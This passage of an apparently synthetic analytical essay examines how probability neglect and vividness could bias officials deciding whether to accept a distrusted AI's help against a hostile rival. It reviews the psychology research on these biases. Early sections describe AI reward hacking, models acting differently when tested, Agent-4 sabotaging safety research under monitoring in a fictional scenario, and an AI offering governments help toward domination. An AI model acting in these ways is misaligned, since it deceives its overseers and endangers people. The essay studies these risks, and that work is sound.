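# Probability neglect and vividness in weighing a visible rival against the risk of AI misalignment

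## What is being compared, and what would a sound comparison require?

Probability neglect is the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be while giving too little weight to how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed it to strong emotion and used it to explain public reactions to toxic waste, plane crashes and terrorism. Psychologists have long asked a related question, whether people give vivid dangers more weight than the odds warrant. Information is vivid when it is concrete, emotionally interesting, easy to picture and close in time or place.

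Both ideas bear on a choice governments may face about whether to accept decisive help against a hostile rival from an AI system whose aims they distrust. The rival is easy to picture because it has a known leadership, army and history. A catastrophe caused by an AI system pursuing the wrong aims has no precedent, so people picturing one have mostly fiction to draw on. If officials weigh the rival more heavily merely because they can picture it, they may accept the help when they should refuse it.

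### The decision

In the simplest form of the comparison, a group faces a visible rival, meaning an identified human adversary with a known record, such as a hostile state. The group can accept or refuse decisive help from a distrusted AI, meaning one that it suspects, but does not know, is misaligned.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this can happen. Developers train AI systems by rewarding measurable stand-ins for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Some already knowingly break rules to get it; the paper cites incident reports from the summer of 2026, including OpenAI's own. Rewards shape a system's behaviour, but good behaviour in training does not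 reveal the system's aims, because many different aims can produce it. Frontier systems can also frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so good test results are limited evidence of alignment. A misaligned system might harm people without malice, as a by-product of pursuing its aims, for instance by using up resources they need.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, illustrates the choice. An American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best AI system, Agent-4, is working against it. Agent-3, an earlier system that monitors Agent-4, finds that adding noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research, almost as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also flag deception and takeover, but they are prone to false alarms. A committee of company leaders and government officials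 must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Worried researchers at the company say that continuing to trust Agent-4 carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Their colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead.

The help might also come as an open offer. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI sending copies of its code to foreign governments and promising to help them towards world domination. Gloor thought governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" would be the most likely to accept. War could make acceptance more likely. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that time pressure and scarcity in smaller wars may push the parties to deploy misaligned systems. They call this part of their work the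 most speculative, and say it depends on how much the safety measures would reduce speed and capability.

### Expected loss and the break-even probability

Expected loss is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the rival's victory would be a loss of 100 for the group and has a 20% chance if the group refuses the AI's help. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.20 × 100 = 20. Accepting removes the rival's threat but carries a chance *q* of an AI catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, so its expected loss is 1,000 × *q*.

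Accepting and refusing have equal expected loss when 1,000 × *q* = 20, so the break-even probability of AI catastrophe is *q* = 2%.

| Chance of AI catastrophe (*q*) | Expected loss if the group accepts | Expected loss if it refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 20 | Accept |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | Refuse |

More generally, the break-even probability is the rival's chance of victory times the harm from that victory, divided by the harm from the AI catastrophe. It rises to 4% if the rival's chance doubles to 40%, and falls to 0.2% if the chance stays at 20% but the catastrophe is ten times worse.

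People can disagree about how bad each outcome would be without making any mistake in reasoning, which makes bias harder to detect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Such officials could be neglecting probability. But someone who sincerely thinks life under the rival would be as bad as the AI catastrophe, and so rates it at 1,000 instead of 100, has a break-even probability of 20% and can consistently accept a 15% risk. A high tolerance for AI risk is therefore poor evidence of distorted judgement until one knows how bad the person thinks defeat would be.

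### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the help works completely. If the help only cut the rival's chance of victory from 20% to 5%, accepting it would still leave an expected loss of 5 from the rival, and the break-even probability would drop to 1.5%. The example also allows only two options, but a real group might buy time for more tests or negotiate with the rival. The chief executive in *AI 2027* proposes a compromise of this kind, with extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

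A more doubtful assumption is that refusal leaves no AI danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Gloor's scenario suggests another reason for doubt, since an AI that one government turns away could take its offer to the next. Suppose that after a refusal a 3% chance of the same catastrophe remains. Refusing now has an expected loss of 20 + 30 = 50, and the break-even probability becomes 5%. The group should therefore refuse only if accepting adds more than two percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

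Whether a state does better to pause AI development can depend heavily on whether its rival keeps going. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both sides. When the states are equally capable, the contest is winner-takes-all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, pausing is the better choice in the model if the catastrophe's harm is at least about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win and the rival also pauses. If the rival races, the harm has to be about 8.9 times the benefit. A state that pauses alone wins only about 18% of the time, and otherwise it loses the contest and still faces the 15% risk from its rival's system.

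A sound comparison also depends on whether anyone can estimate *q*. Sunstein distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. He allows that under uncertainty people might do well to follow the maximin principle, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, that rule always favours refusal, because 1,000 is worse than 100 whatever the value of *q*. So a group that refuses without discussing probability has made a mistake if it ignored usable estimates, but not necessarily otherwise.

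Rough estimates exist. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on expert surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, and in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes on that scale. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge significant uncertainty in the studies behind these figures. The figures are also about advanced AI in general, so a government would still have to judge the particular system it was considering, using the evidence it had about that system.

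### Why small probabilities decide it

In the base case, raising *q* from 1% to 5% reverses the right choice. In conversation both figures pass for "unlikely", so an official who hears only that word can't tell which choice is right. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people often don't keep track of such differences, and may value the removal of a fearsome risk nearly equally even when the probabilities differ by a factor of 20 or more. If *q* rises by a factor of 20, from 0.5% to 10%, the expected loss from accepting rises from 5 to 100.

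Experience is a poor guide to rare, large losses. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes a financial instrument that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It loses about $10 each time on average, yet an investor who tried it thirty times would more likely than not see only gains. An AI system that has behaved well on every task so far could likewise carry a small risk of harm large enough to outweigh its benefits.

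Some decision-makers have fixed a tolerable probability in advance. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower. In the example, accepting the AI's help would have an expected loss of 0.003 if the probability of catastrophe were three in a million, and 150 if it were the 15% in the model by Roussel and colleagues. A group that asks only whether an AI catastrophe is "possible" will answer yes in both cases.

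A sound judgement can take into account more than expected loss. Sunstein points out that a cautious person might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing $900, even though the expected loss is only 90 cents. But caution doesn't justify paying the same $100 if the risk of that loss falls to 1 in 100,000.

### Availability and neglect

Vivid information could distort the comparison in more than one way. One is through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a question from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about whether a random English word is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. R is more common as the third letter, but most people choose the first because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park". The shortcut usually works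 because common things tend to be easy to recall, but a dramatic event can be easy to recall for reasons unrelated to how often it happens.

Probability neglect is a different failure from relying on availability. In Sunstein's account, people who rely on availability judge how likely an outcome is by whether examples come to mind, so they can get it wrong. People who neglect probability react to the outcome they picture without considering how likely it is.

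Suppose a government's rival has a true 20% chance of winning. Officials misled by availability might put the chance at 50% because past invasions come easily to mind. They would then estimate the expected loss from refusing the AI's help at 50 and accept that help at any AI risk up to 5%. Officials showing probability neglect might know and even cite the correct 20%, but still react as though defeat were certain. They would put the loss from refusing at 100 and accept an AI risk of up to 10%. Better intelligence would correct the first group's estimate but do little for the second group, who already have the right figure and don't use it.

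Sunstein concedes that in practice it is often hard to tell which of the two is driving behaviour. Experimenters can partly separate them by stating the probability and varying it, as Sunstein did with cancer risks in drinking water.

Probability neglect can also lead people to disregard a danger entirely. Sunstein observes that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", and that some risks stay "off-screen" while others, statistically not much larger, come "on-screen" and change what people do. An official who regards AI catastrophe as science fiction may have left it out of consideration without ever judging it improbable.

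### The hypothesis

The claim under examination is that people give the visible rival too much weight and the AI danger too little. Sunstein warns that availability can produce excessive controls on small risks that come easily to mind and insufficient controls on large ones that do not. Whether a hostile state and a misaligned AI fit this general pattern is an empirical question, and each part of the claim needs its own evidence.

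For the rival, a sound comparison would have to show that people respond to a human enemy more strongly than the probability and severity of the threat justify. Sunstein (2003) makes a similar argument about terrorism in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, saying that people are often far more concerned about it than about statistically larger risks of ordinary life. A hostile state with a large army may be a different case, because fear of it could be well founded.

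For AI, the evidence would have to show that the lack of precedent leads people to underestimate the danger. Yudkowsky conjectures that this happens with human extinction in general, since nobody has ever experienced it, and research on how people imagine unprecedented events is relevant here. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction because they lack concrete evidence and experience of it. They add that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a good reply to someone who dismisses the danger outright, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is. Without some idea of its size, nobody can say that people underestimate it.

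Evidence for one part also cannot replace evidence for the other, because the two errors might offset each other. If people doubled both the rival's chance of victory and the chance of an AI catastrophe, they would still switch from accepting to refusing at a true *q* of 2%, as they should. The comparison goes wrong only when people inflate or shrink one danger more than the other. They might inflate the AI risk more, since a machine escaping human control is also a frightening story. A government that did so might refuse help that carried a 0.1% risk, and so choose an expected loss of 20 over an expected loss of 1.

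## Do strong feelings make people ignore probability?

Sunstein attributes probability neglect to strong emotion. He argues that people take reasonable account of the odds when an outcome leaves them fairly calm, but lose sight of them when it is affect-rich, meaning that just thinking about it produces strong feeling. A painful shock, for example, is more affect-rich than a small fine. The best-known evidence for this explanation is weaker than its reputation, and some lesser-known experiments support it better.

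### Kisses and electric shocks

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) tested the idea with imaginary prizes and penalties. In one study, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. The kiss was the choice of 35% when they imagined being certain to get what they picked, but of 70% when they imagined only a 1% chance of getting it. Someone who prefers $50 to the kiss should also prefer a 1% chance of $50 to a 1% chance of the kiss. The switch is hard to explain unless the small chance counted for more when the prize was a kiss.

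Another study compared a $500 discount on tuition with a $500 coupon towards a dream trip to Paris and Rome. The probability of winning affected students' valuations less when the prize was the trip.

Writers on probability neglect quote the shock study most often. Some participants imagined an experiment with a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others imagined one with a chance of a $20 penalty. The probability varied between participants, and each named the most they would pay to avoid taking part.

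| Outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Someone who cared only about expected loss would pay 20 cents to avoid a 1% chance of the $20 penalty and $19.80 to avoid a 99% chance. People overpaid somewhat to avoid the small chance, but they clearly took the odds into account, which they barely did with the shock. If avoiding a near-certain shock was worth roughly $10 to them, avoiding a 1% chance should have been worth about 10 cents, but the median person offered $7, or 70 times as much.

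Sunstein called this study the clearest confirmation of probability neglect. But the difference might reflect arithmetic as much as fear, because anyone can work out 1% of a $20 fine, while nobody knows offhand what 1% of a shock is worth.

### Why feelings might flatten the odds

Rottenstreich and Hsee explained their results with an idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In prospect theory, people act as if they replaced each probability with a "decision weight". The weight rises steeply near 0%, slowly through the middle of the range, and steeply again near 100%. An increase from 0% to 1% therefore matters more to people than an increase from 30% to 31%.

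They proposed that the curve is steeper at the ends and flatter in the middle for affect-rich outcomes. A 1% chance of a shock is enough to produce fear, and raising the chance to 99% adds little. In their account, the curve adds no weight to a guaranteed kiss, but it adds more weight to a 1% chance of a kiss than to a 1% chance of cash.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) gave a fuller account of why this might happen, though Hsee was a co-author, so it isn't independent support. People assess how likely and how bad an outcome is, but they also feel fear or dread at the moment of choosing. The risk-as-feelings hypothesis is that when the assessment and the feeling differ, as they can, the feeling often determines their choice. Feelings come largely from mental images, which don't show how likely an outcome is. Someone picturing a lottery win imagines much the same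 thing whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million.

The best evidence about feelings comes from experiments with real shocks. Participants knew the probability of a shock and waited through a countdown while experimenters measured their heart rate and skin conductance. They reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability made no difference to their arousal unless it was zero.

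Those experiments measured arousal, though, and a person can be equally frightened by two risks and still choose sensibly between them. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Weber and Hsee in which people said how much they would pay for risky investments and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. Their worry depended little on the probabilities, but the amounts they would pay did. So people can take probabilities into account in their decisions even when their feelings barely reflect them, at least when the stakes are money.

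### Arsenic, nuclear waste and terrorism

Sunstein looked for the effect in a more realistic setting, asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student considered a risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The students chose from seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more".

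| Cancer risk | Plain description: mean (median) | Vivid description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

A tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. Sunstein had predicted a smaller increase with the vivid description, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. He still called the result "highly suggestive" because it agreed with other findings.

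The dollar amounts are weaker evidence than the percentages. The higher risk added $123 to the mean payment with the plain description and $108 with the vivid one, which is nearly the same. These means fit about as well with a simpler reading, that the gruesome wording added roughly $50 to what students would pay at either level of risk. Paying more for that reason need not be a mistake because, as Sunstein acknowledged, some students may have thought they were paying to avoid an especially horrific death. The medians support his hypothesis better, since the median with the vivid description was $100 at both risks. But he advised caution about them too, because the students had no option between $100 and $200.

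The experiment gives firmer evidence that people handle small probabilities badly in general. Across both descriptions, ten times the risk only about doubled the mean payment, from $104 to $221, a statistically significant increase. People have this difficulty even when nothing has been done to frighten them. Sunstein cites work by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. An official who fails to distinguish two small AI risks may therefore not be reacting to fear.

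Peter Sandman and colleagues found a larger effect of feeling when they compared radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, with radon, a natural gas that mostly doesn't. People saw nuclear waste as much more threatening than radon at the same level of risk. According to Sunstein, the effect of outrage was almost as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. People also responded the same way to nuclear waste whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. However, they were reporting how threatened they felt and what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would actually do.

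Johnson, Hershey and colleagues found in 1993 that people would pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for flight insurance covering death from "all possible causes", even though the second policy includes everything in the first. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute the result to the fearful images that terrorism brings to mind, and Sunstein argues that such images crowd out thoughts of probability. But the experiment didn't vary the probability of an attack. People may instead have judged terrorist attacks more likely because they could easily think of them, which would be the availability heuristic. The result shows that vivid wording can distort what people will pay, but it is consistent with both explanations.

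### The kiss study in a larger sample

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology studies, using methods that reviewers had approved in advance. One was the kiss study, this time with 7,218 people instead of 40. When the prize was certain, 51% chose the kiss, and when the chance was 1%, 47% did. The original study had found a large shift towards the kiss at low probability, but the repeat found a small shift away from it.

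In standardised units, the original estimate of the effect was *d* = 0.74 and the new estimate is *d* = −0.08. The original was imprecise, with a margin of error from just above zero to 1.74. The new margin runs from −0.13 to −0.03, which rules out anything like the first result. An effect as small as −0.08 hardly needs a theory to explain it, but the kiss study no longer provides evidence for probability neglect.

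Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock study or the comparison of the trip with the tuition discount. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page, part of an online atlas of replication attempts, lists no other replication of the paper. So the $7 and $10 figures have not been directly retested. There is still reason to be cautious about them, because they come from the same paper as the kiss result, and the median effect across the 28 findings in *Many Labs 2* shrank from 0.60 to 0.15.

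*A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007) provides a less direct check. The researchers had people choose between lotteries whose outcomes were real electric shocks, and estimated the probability-weighting curve from the choices. People did distort the probabilities, but the estimates were similar to those from earlier lottery studies. If shocks flattened the curve as drastically as the $7 and $10 suggest, a difference should have been visible. The comparison is between separate studies with different participants, so it isn't conclusive.

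### The affect gap

Better evidence comes from experiments that compare how the same person chooses between outcomes that evoke strong feelings and between matching sums of money. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, first asked 40 students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a medicine without a given side effect, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of a side effect. They also chose between pairs of lotteries that replaced each side effect with the sum the student would pay to avoid it.

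Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug carries a 15% chance of fever, an expected loss of 3 francs, and another carries a 10% chance of insomnia, an expected loss of 2.50 francs. A student who weighs outcomes by their probability would therefore take the second drug. One who ignores probability and avoids the worse outcome, a rule psychologists call minimax, would take the first. In the money version, the student chooses between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

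Students reversed their preference between the drug problem and its money equivalent 46% of the time, although their choices would have matched if they had valued the outcomes consistently and used the same rule throughout. Pachur and colleagues worked out which rule best fitted each student. With money, weighing by probability fitted 60% of students and minimax fitted 5%. With side effects, weighing by probability fitted 30% and minimax 45%. The proportion who seemed to be guessing was no higher with side effects than with money, which counts against the idea that the drug choices were merely careless. A second study, with hotel amenities as prizes, found a similar but smaller shift among 80 students.

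In a third study, 96 students clicked boxes on a screen to reveal the probabilities and outcomes hidden behind them. In the money problems they opened outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.5 times each per problem. In the drug problems they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. This supports the idea that feeling draws attention away from the odds, but only modestly, since students who had no use for probabilities would not have kept checking them.

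Another possible explanation is that people still used probabilities with the drugs but weighted them along a flatter curve, as Rottenstreich and Hsee had proposed. In the pooled data, that model fitted the drug choices about as well as minimax did. *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015) tested the two explanations against each other with 82 students and 44 pairs of problems, enough to fit the models to each person. The table gives its results for the 42 students who saw side effects without a price attached, alongside results from the two earlier studies of side effects.

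| Study | Weighed by probability: money | Weighed by probability: side effects | Minimax: money | Minimax: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues, 40 students | 60% | 30% | 5% | 45% |
| Pachur and colleagues, 96 students | 73% | 20% | 21% | 76% |
| Suter and colleagues, 42 students | 95% | 29% | 0% | 31% |

With side effects, some people ignored probability and others used it, probably in a distorted way. For the largest group in the study by Suter and colleagues, 40% of the students, no model predicted the drug choices better than chance. Their behaviour is evidence that the usual account of choice fails for affect-rich outcomes, but it isn't evidence of probability neglect in particular.

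Suter and colleagues also addressed the objection that the gap arises because only money comes with numbers. They showed half of the students each side effect alongside the price that student had put on it, for example "fever (15 Sfr)". The gap remained about the same size, so a lack of numbers is probably not the main cause.

It is harder to say whether feeling is the cause. On a ten-point scale of how upset they would be, students gave the side effects an average of 6.3 and the matching sums of money 5.7. That is a small difference in feeling to account for such a large difference in choice. Suter and colleagues answer that the pattern also appears within each type of problem. Among money losses alone, people were less sensitive to probability when the losses were more upsetting. But the more upsetting losses were also much bigger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so size might explain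 the result equally well.

### Time pressure and real consequences

People might ignore probability because strong feelings use up the mental capacity they need to weigh it. If so, time pressure should make them ignore it more. Philips, Pachur and colleagues tested this in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* with 153 students in Belgium. They told about half the students to decide as fast as possible and the rest to take their time. The hurried group took a median of 3.0 seconds per choice, and the others took 4.8.

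The affect gap appeared again. With money, most students in both groups weighed outcomes by probability (81% of the hurried group and 89% of the others). With side effects, 61% of the hurried group and 62% of the others were best described by a rule that avoids the more upsetting outcome. The time pressure was mild and the hurried students did not report more stress, so we can learn little from the experiment about real emergencies. But it suggests that a few more seconds of thought would not make people consider the odds. Philips and colleagues speculate that people may be trying to avoid regret, or that an upsetting outcome attracts attention, but they tested neither idea.

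Philips and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Popovic, Pachur and Gaissmaier in which the gap between medical and monetary choices persisted when people chose for someone else, as officials do, even though choosing for others might be expected to cool their feelings.

Nearly all these choices were hypothetical. *Money does not stink* is a partial exception, because its participants risked smelling real unpleasant odours. They were less sensitive to probability with the odours than with matched losses of money. Berns and colleagues' result with real shocks points the other way. Together, the experiments make it likely that affect-rich outcomes often reduce people's use of probability, but they don't show that most people stop using it.

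### What neglect predicts for the decision

In the base case, a group that ignores probability compares only the two losses, 100 for defeat and 1,000 for an AI catastrophe. It therefore refuses the AI's help, as it would under the maximin (or minimax) principle. Refusing is a mistake whenever *q*, the chance of the catastrophe, is below the break-even point of 2%.

Pure neglect makes a group too cautious about the AI, whereas the hypothesis about visible rivals predicts that the group will accept too much AI risk. The officials imagined earlier treated defeat as certain and so accepted an AI risk of up to 10%. They ignored the probability of losing to the rival but still used the probability of an AI catastrophe. Neglect leads to acceptance only when it is one-sided in this way, or when the AI catastrophe barely registers.

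The risk of an AI catastrophe might fail to register because it arouses little feeling. A group could rate the catastrophe at 1,000 on paper and still find the thought of defeat by a rival more upsetting. Loewenstein and colleagues note that flood insurance is hard to sell even when governments subsidise it heavily, and suggest that people underinsure against hazards they don't picture vividly. If an AI catastrophe is also hard to picture vividly, a group that compared its feelings about the two outcomes would favour accepting the AI's help.

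Or the group might treat the catastrophe as impossible. Sunstein describes insurance experiments in which people paid almost nothing to cover risks below some threshold, and far more than the expected loss for risks above it. Officials who round a 5% AI risk down to zero would accept the help and take on an expected loss of 50 to avoid one of 20. Because the weighting curve is steep near zero, persuading officials that the chance is 1% instead of zero could change their reaction a great deal, although 1% is still below break-even. Raising their estimate from 1% to 15% might change it very little, although that increase should reverse their decision.

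Probability neglect also affects how the group values partial help. Suppose the AI can only cut the rival's chance of victory from 20% to 5%. This lowers the expected loss from the rival by three quarters, but officials who react only to the thought of defeat would feel no relief, because defeat is still possible.

The curves that Suter and colleagues fitted give a less extreme version. Their formula for the decision weight is

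*w*(*p*) = *δp*^*γ* / (*δp*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)

where *p* is the probability, *γ* measures sensitivity to changes in it, and *δ* raises or lowers the whole curve. For students who saw no prices beside the side effects, the averages were *γ* = 0.49 and *δ* = 1.72 with money, and *γ* = 0.34 and *δ* = 5.58 with side effects. Those averages give the following weights.

| Probability | Weight on the money curve | Weight on the side-effects curve |
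|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.78 |

If officials weighed defeat as the students weighed side effects, cutting its chance from 20% to 5% would feel like a gain of about 11 percentage points, not 15. Removing the last 5% would feel like a gain of 67 points, not 5. Officials would somewhat undervalue partial help and greatly overvalue a promise to end the threat completely. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a real-life example in which people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. A distrusted AI that promised total victory would benefit from the same tendency.

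We can apply the same weights to the choice itself. If *q* is 2%, accepting and refusing are really equal. Suppose that the rival stirs strong feelings and the AI does not. We then use the side-effects curve to weight the chance of defeat and the money curve to weight the chance of an AI catastrophe. Defeat counts for 0.78 × 100 = 78, and the AI catastrophe for 0.20 × 1,000 = 200. The group still refuses, because even the money curve exaggerates small probabilities.

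The answer changes if people are also insensitive to the size of a loss. In the same students' money choices, a loss ten times larger counted only about twice as much. On that scale, defeat would count for 0.78 and the AI catastrophe for about 0.43, and the group would accept. These calculations are based on students' choices between imaginary medicines and fines, so they illustrate a mechanism and don't forecast what a government would do. But they suggest that failing to feel how much worse the AI catastrophe would be could matter more than neglecting its probability.

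The real decision requires weighing a frightening outcome against a dull one, which participants in the affect-gap experiments also never had to do. They chose between two drugs or between two sums of money. The kiss study did compare a stirring outcome with a plain one, but both were prizes, and that result disappeared in the larger sample.

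## Does a vivid danger take attention away from a less vivid one?

Officials considering an offer from a distrusted AI would have to think about two dangers at once, a vivid one from a rival and a less vivid one from the AI. The vivid danger seems likely to crowd out the other, which could mean several things. A vivid account of the rival might persuade officials more than a dull one would. It might draw their attention away from a report on AI risk beside it. Or worry about the rival might reduce their worry about AI.

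These effects can occur separately. An official might find the report on AI risk entirely convincing and still spend the week reading about the rival's missile tests. Another might read about both dangers with equal care but worry only about the missiles. Researchers have tested each effect, mostly with advertisements, health messages and opinion surveys, and the evidence is much stronger for some effects than for others.

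### Are vivid messages more persuasive?

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information influences people more than dull information, partly because it holds their attention and stays in their memory. Two years later Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little evidence of this effect, which they called "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, 2016).

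Weak attempts to make a message vivid could explain why some experiments found no effect, but not why the vivid message was less persuasive in others. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, point out that many of the experiments made messages vivid in questionable ways, such as by comparing an audiovisual message with a printed one. Most experimenters also never checked whether participants found the vivid version more vivid.

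Collins, Taylor and colleagues suggested in 1988 that the vividness effect might be an illusion. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the messages did no more to change their attitudes than dull ones did. This evidence is thin, because the experiment that Blondé and Girandola later included in their analysis had only 33 students, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Still, it is a reason for caution about the hypothesis that people give a visible rival too much weight. If people overestimate the power of vivid messages, the hypothesis sounding right is little evidence that it is true.

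Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments from 27 articles. In each, experimenters randomly assigned people to a vivid or a dull version of a message, for example a photograph or a scientific diagram, and then measured their attitudes, intentions, or both. The vivid versions were more persuasive, with an average effect of *d* = 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. The effect on attitudes is modest. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the vivid one would have the more favourable attitude about 59% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if vividness did nothing.

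The analysis's total sample of 7,575 is the sum of the 4,468 people in the attitude results and the 3,107 in the intention results, so it counts people twice if they were in both. Seventeen of the experiments measured both outcomes. The samples of the individual experiments add up to about 5,200 people.

The averages are probably too high. Blondé and Girandola dropped 30 of the 57 eligible articles because they couldn't obtain the full text or the necessary figures. They also left out any non-significant result reported without means and standard deviations, and most of these results would have lowered the averages. The averages also depend heavily on a few extreme experiments.

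| Experiments included | Effect on attitudes (number of experiments) | Effect on intentions (number of experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 (37) | 0.39 (23) |
| Without outliers | 0.17 (31) | 0.22 (19) |
| Without small samples | 0.22 (25) | 0.32 (18) |

When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the effects remained statistically significant but shrank by almost half, though they describe the findings as unchanged. In another check, they removed every experiment in which vividness had reduced persuasion, which could only raise the average. They also looked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. A plot of the results was lopsided in the way such bias would produce, but a formal test fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). Their conclusion that bias was unlikely seems too confident. An effect of about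 0.2 is a safer guess than 0.3 or 0.4.

The effect also varies widely. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effect on attitudes in a new experiment of the same kind could plausibly range from −0.4 to 1.0. Such variation is normal in persuasion research. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, examined 1,149 studies of 30 choices in designing a message, such as whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The average effect of a choice was typically a correlation of about 0.10 (a *d* of about 0.2), and the option that worked better on average did not reliably work better in the next study.

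### When does vividness persuade?

Blondé and Girandola looked for conditions that might explain the variation. Vividness had larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message, as one would expect if vividness works by making information easy to recall. But only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions had measured memory. Personal testimonials had a larger effect on intentions than other kinds of vividness, although only five experiments had used them.

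Vividness also changed attitudes more when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, than when it was unpleasant, such as testing for HIV. There was no such difference for intentions. Invasion and AI catastrophe are both unpleasant, so the overall average may overstate how much vivid details about either would change officials' attitudes.

Kisielius and Sternthal explained the mixed results differently in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984). They proposed that vividness makes a message more or less persuasive depending on how favourable the information that comes to mind is. A frightening description of a rival's army might therefore lead one official to accept the AI's help and another to seek a settlement with the rival, depending on what else the description brought to mind.

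Governments can hear about a rival through stories of past invasions but about AI catastrophe mostly through forecasts, so it matters whether stories outweigh statistics. Freling (2014) describes a substantial body of research in which anecdotes outweigh more reliable statistics. Three of the experiments that Blondé and Girandola pooled compared the two directly. De Wit, Das and Vet (2008) found a very large advantage for the story (*d* = 2.22), Hong and Park (2012) found a negligible one (0.12), and Keller and Block (1997) found −0.08. Stories can therefore have a much larger effect than statistics, but we can't assume they will in a particular case.

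All of these experiments measured attitudes or intentions. They did not test whether vividness changes how likely people think an event is, which matters at least as much for the break-even calculation.

### What happens when messages compete for attention?

Taylor and Thompson had an explanation for the weak results they found. In most experiments, people know they should concentrate on the message, so the dull version gets as much attention as the vivid one. Outside the laboratory, many things compete for people's attention. If vividness works by drawing attention away from other things, an experiment with nothing else to attend to would miss the effect.

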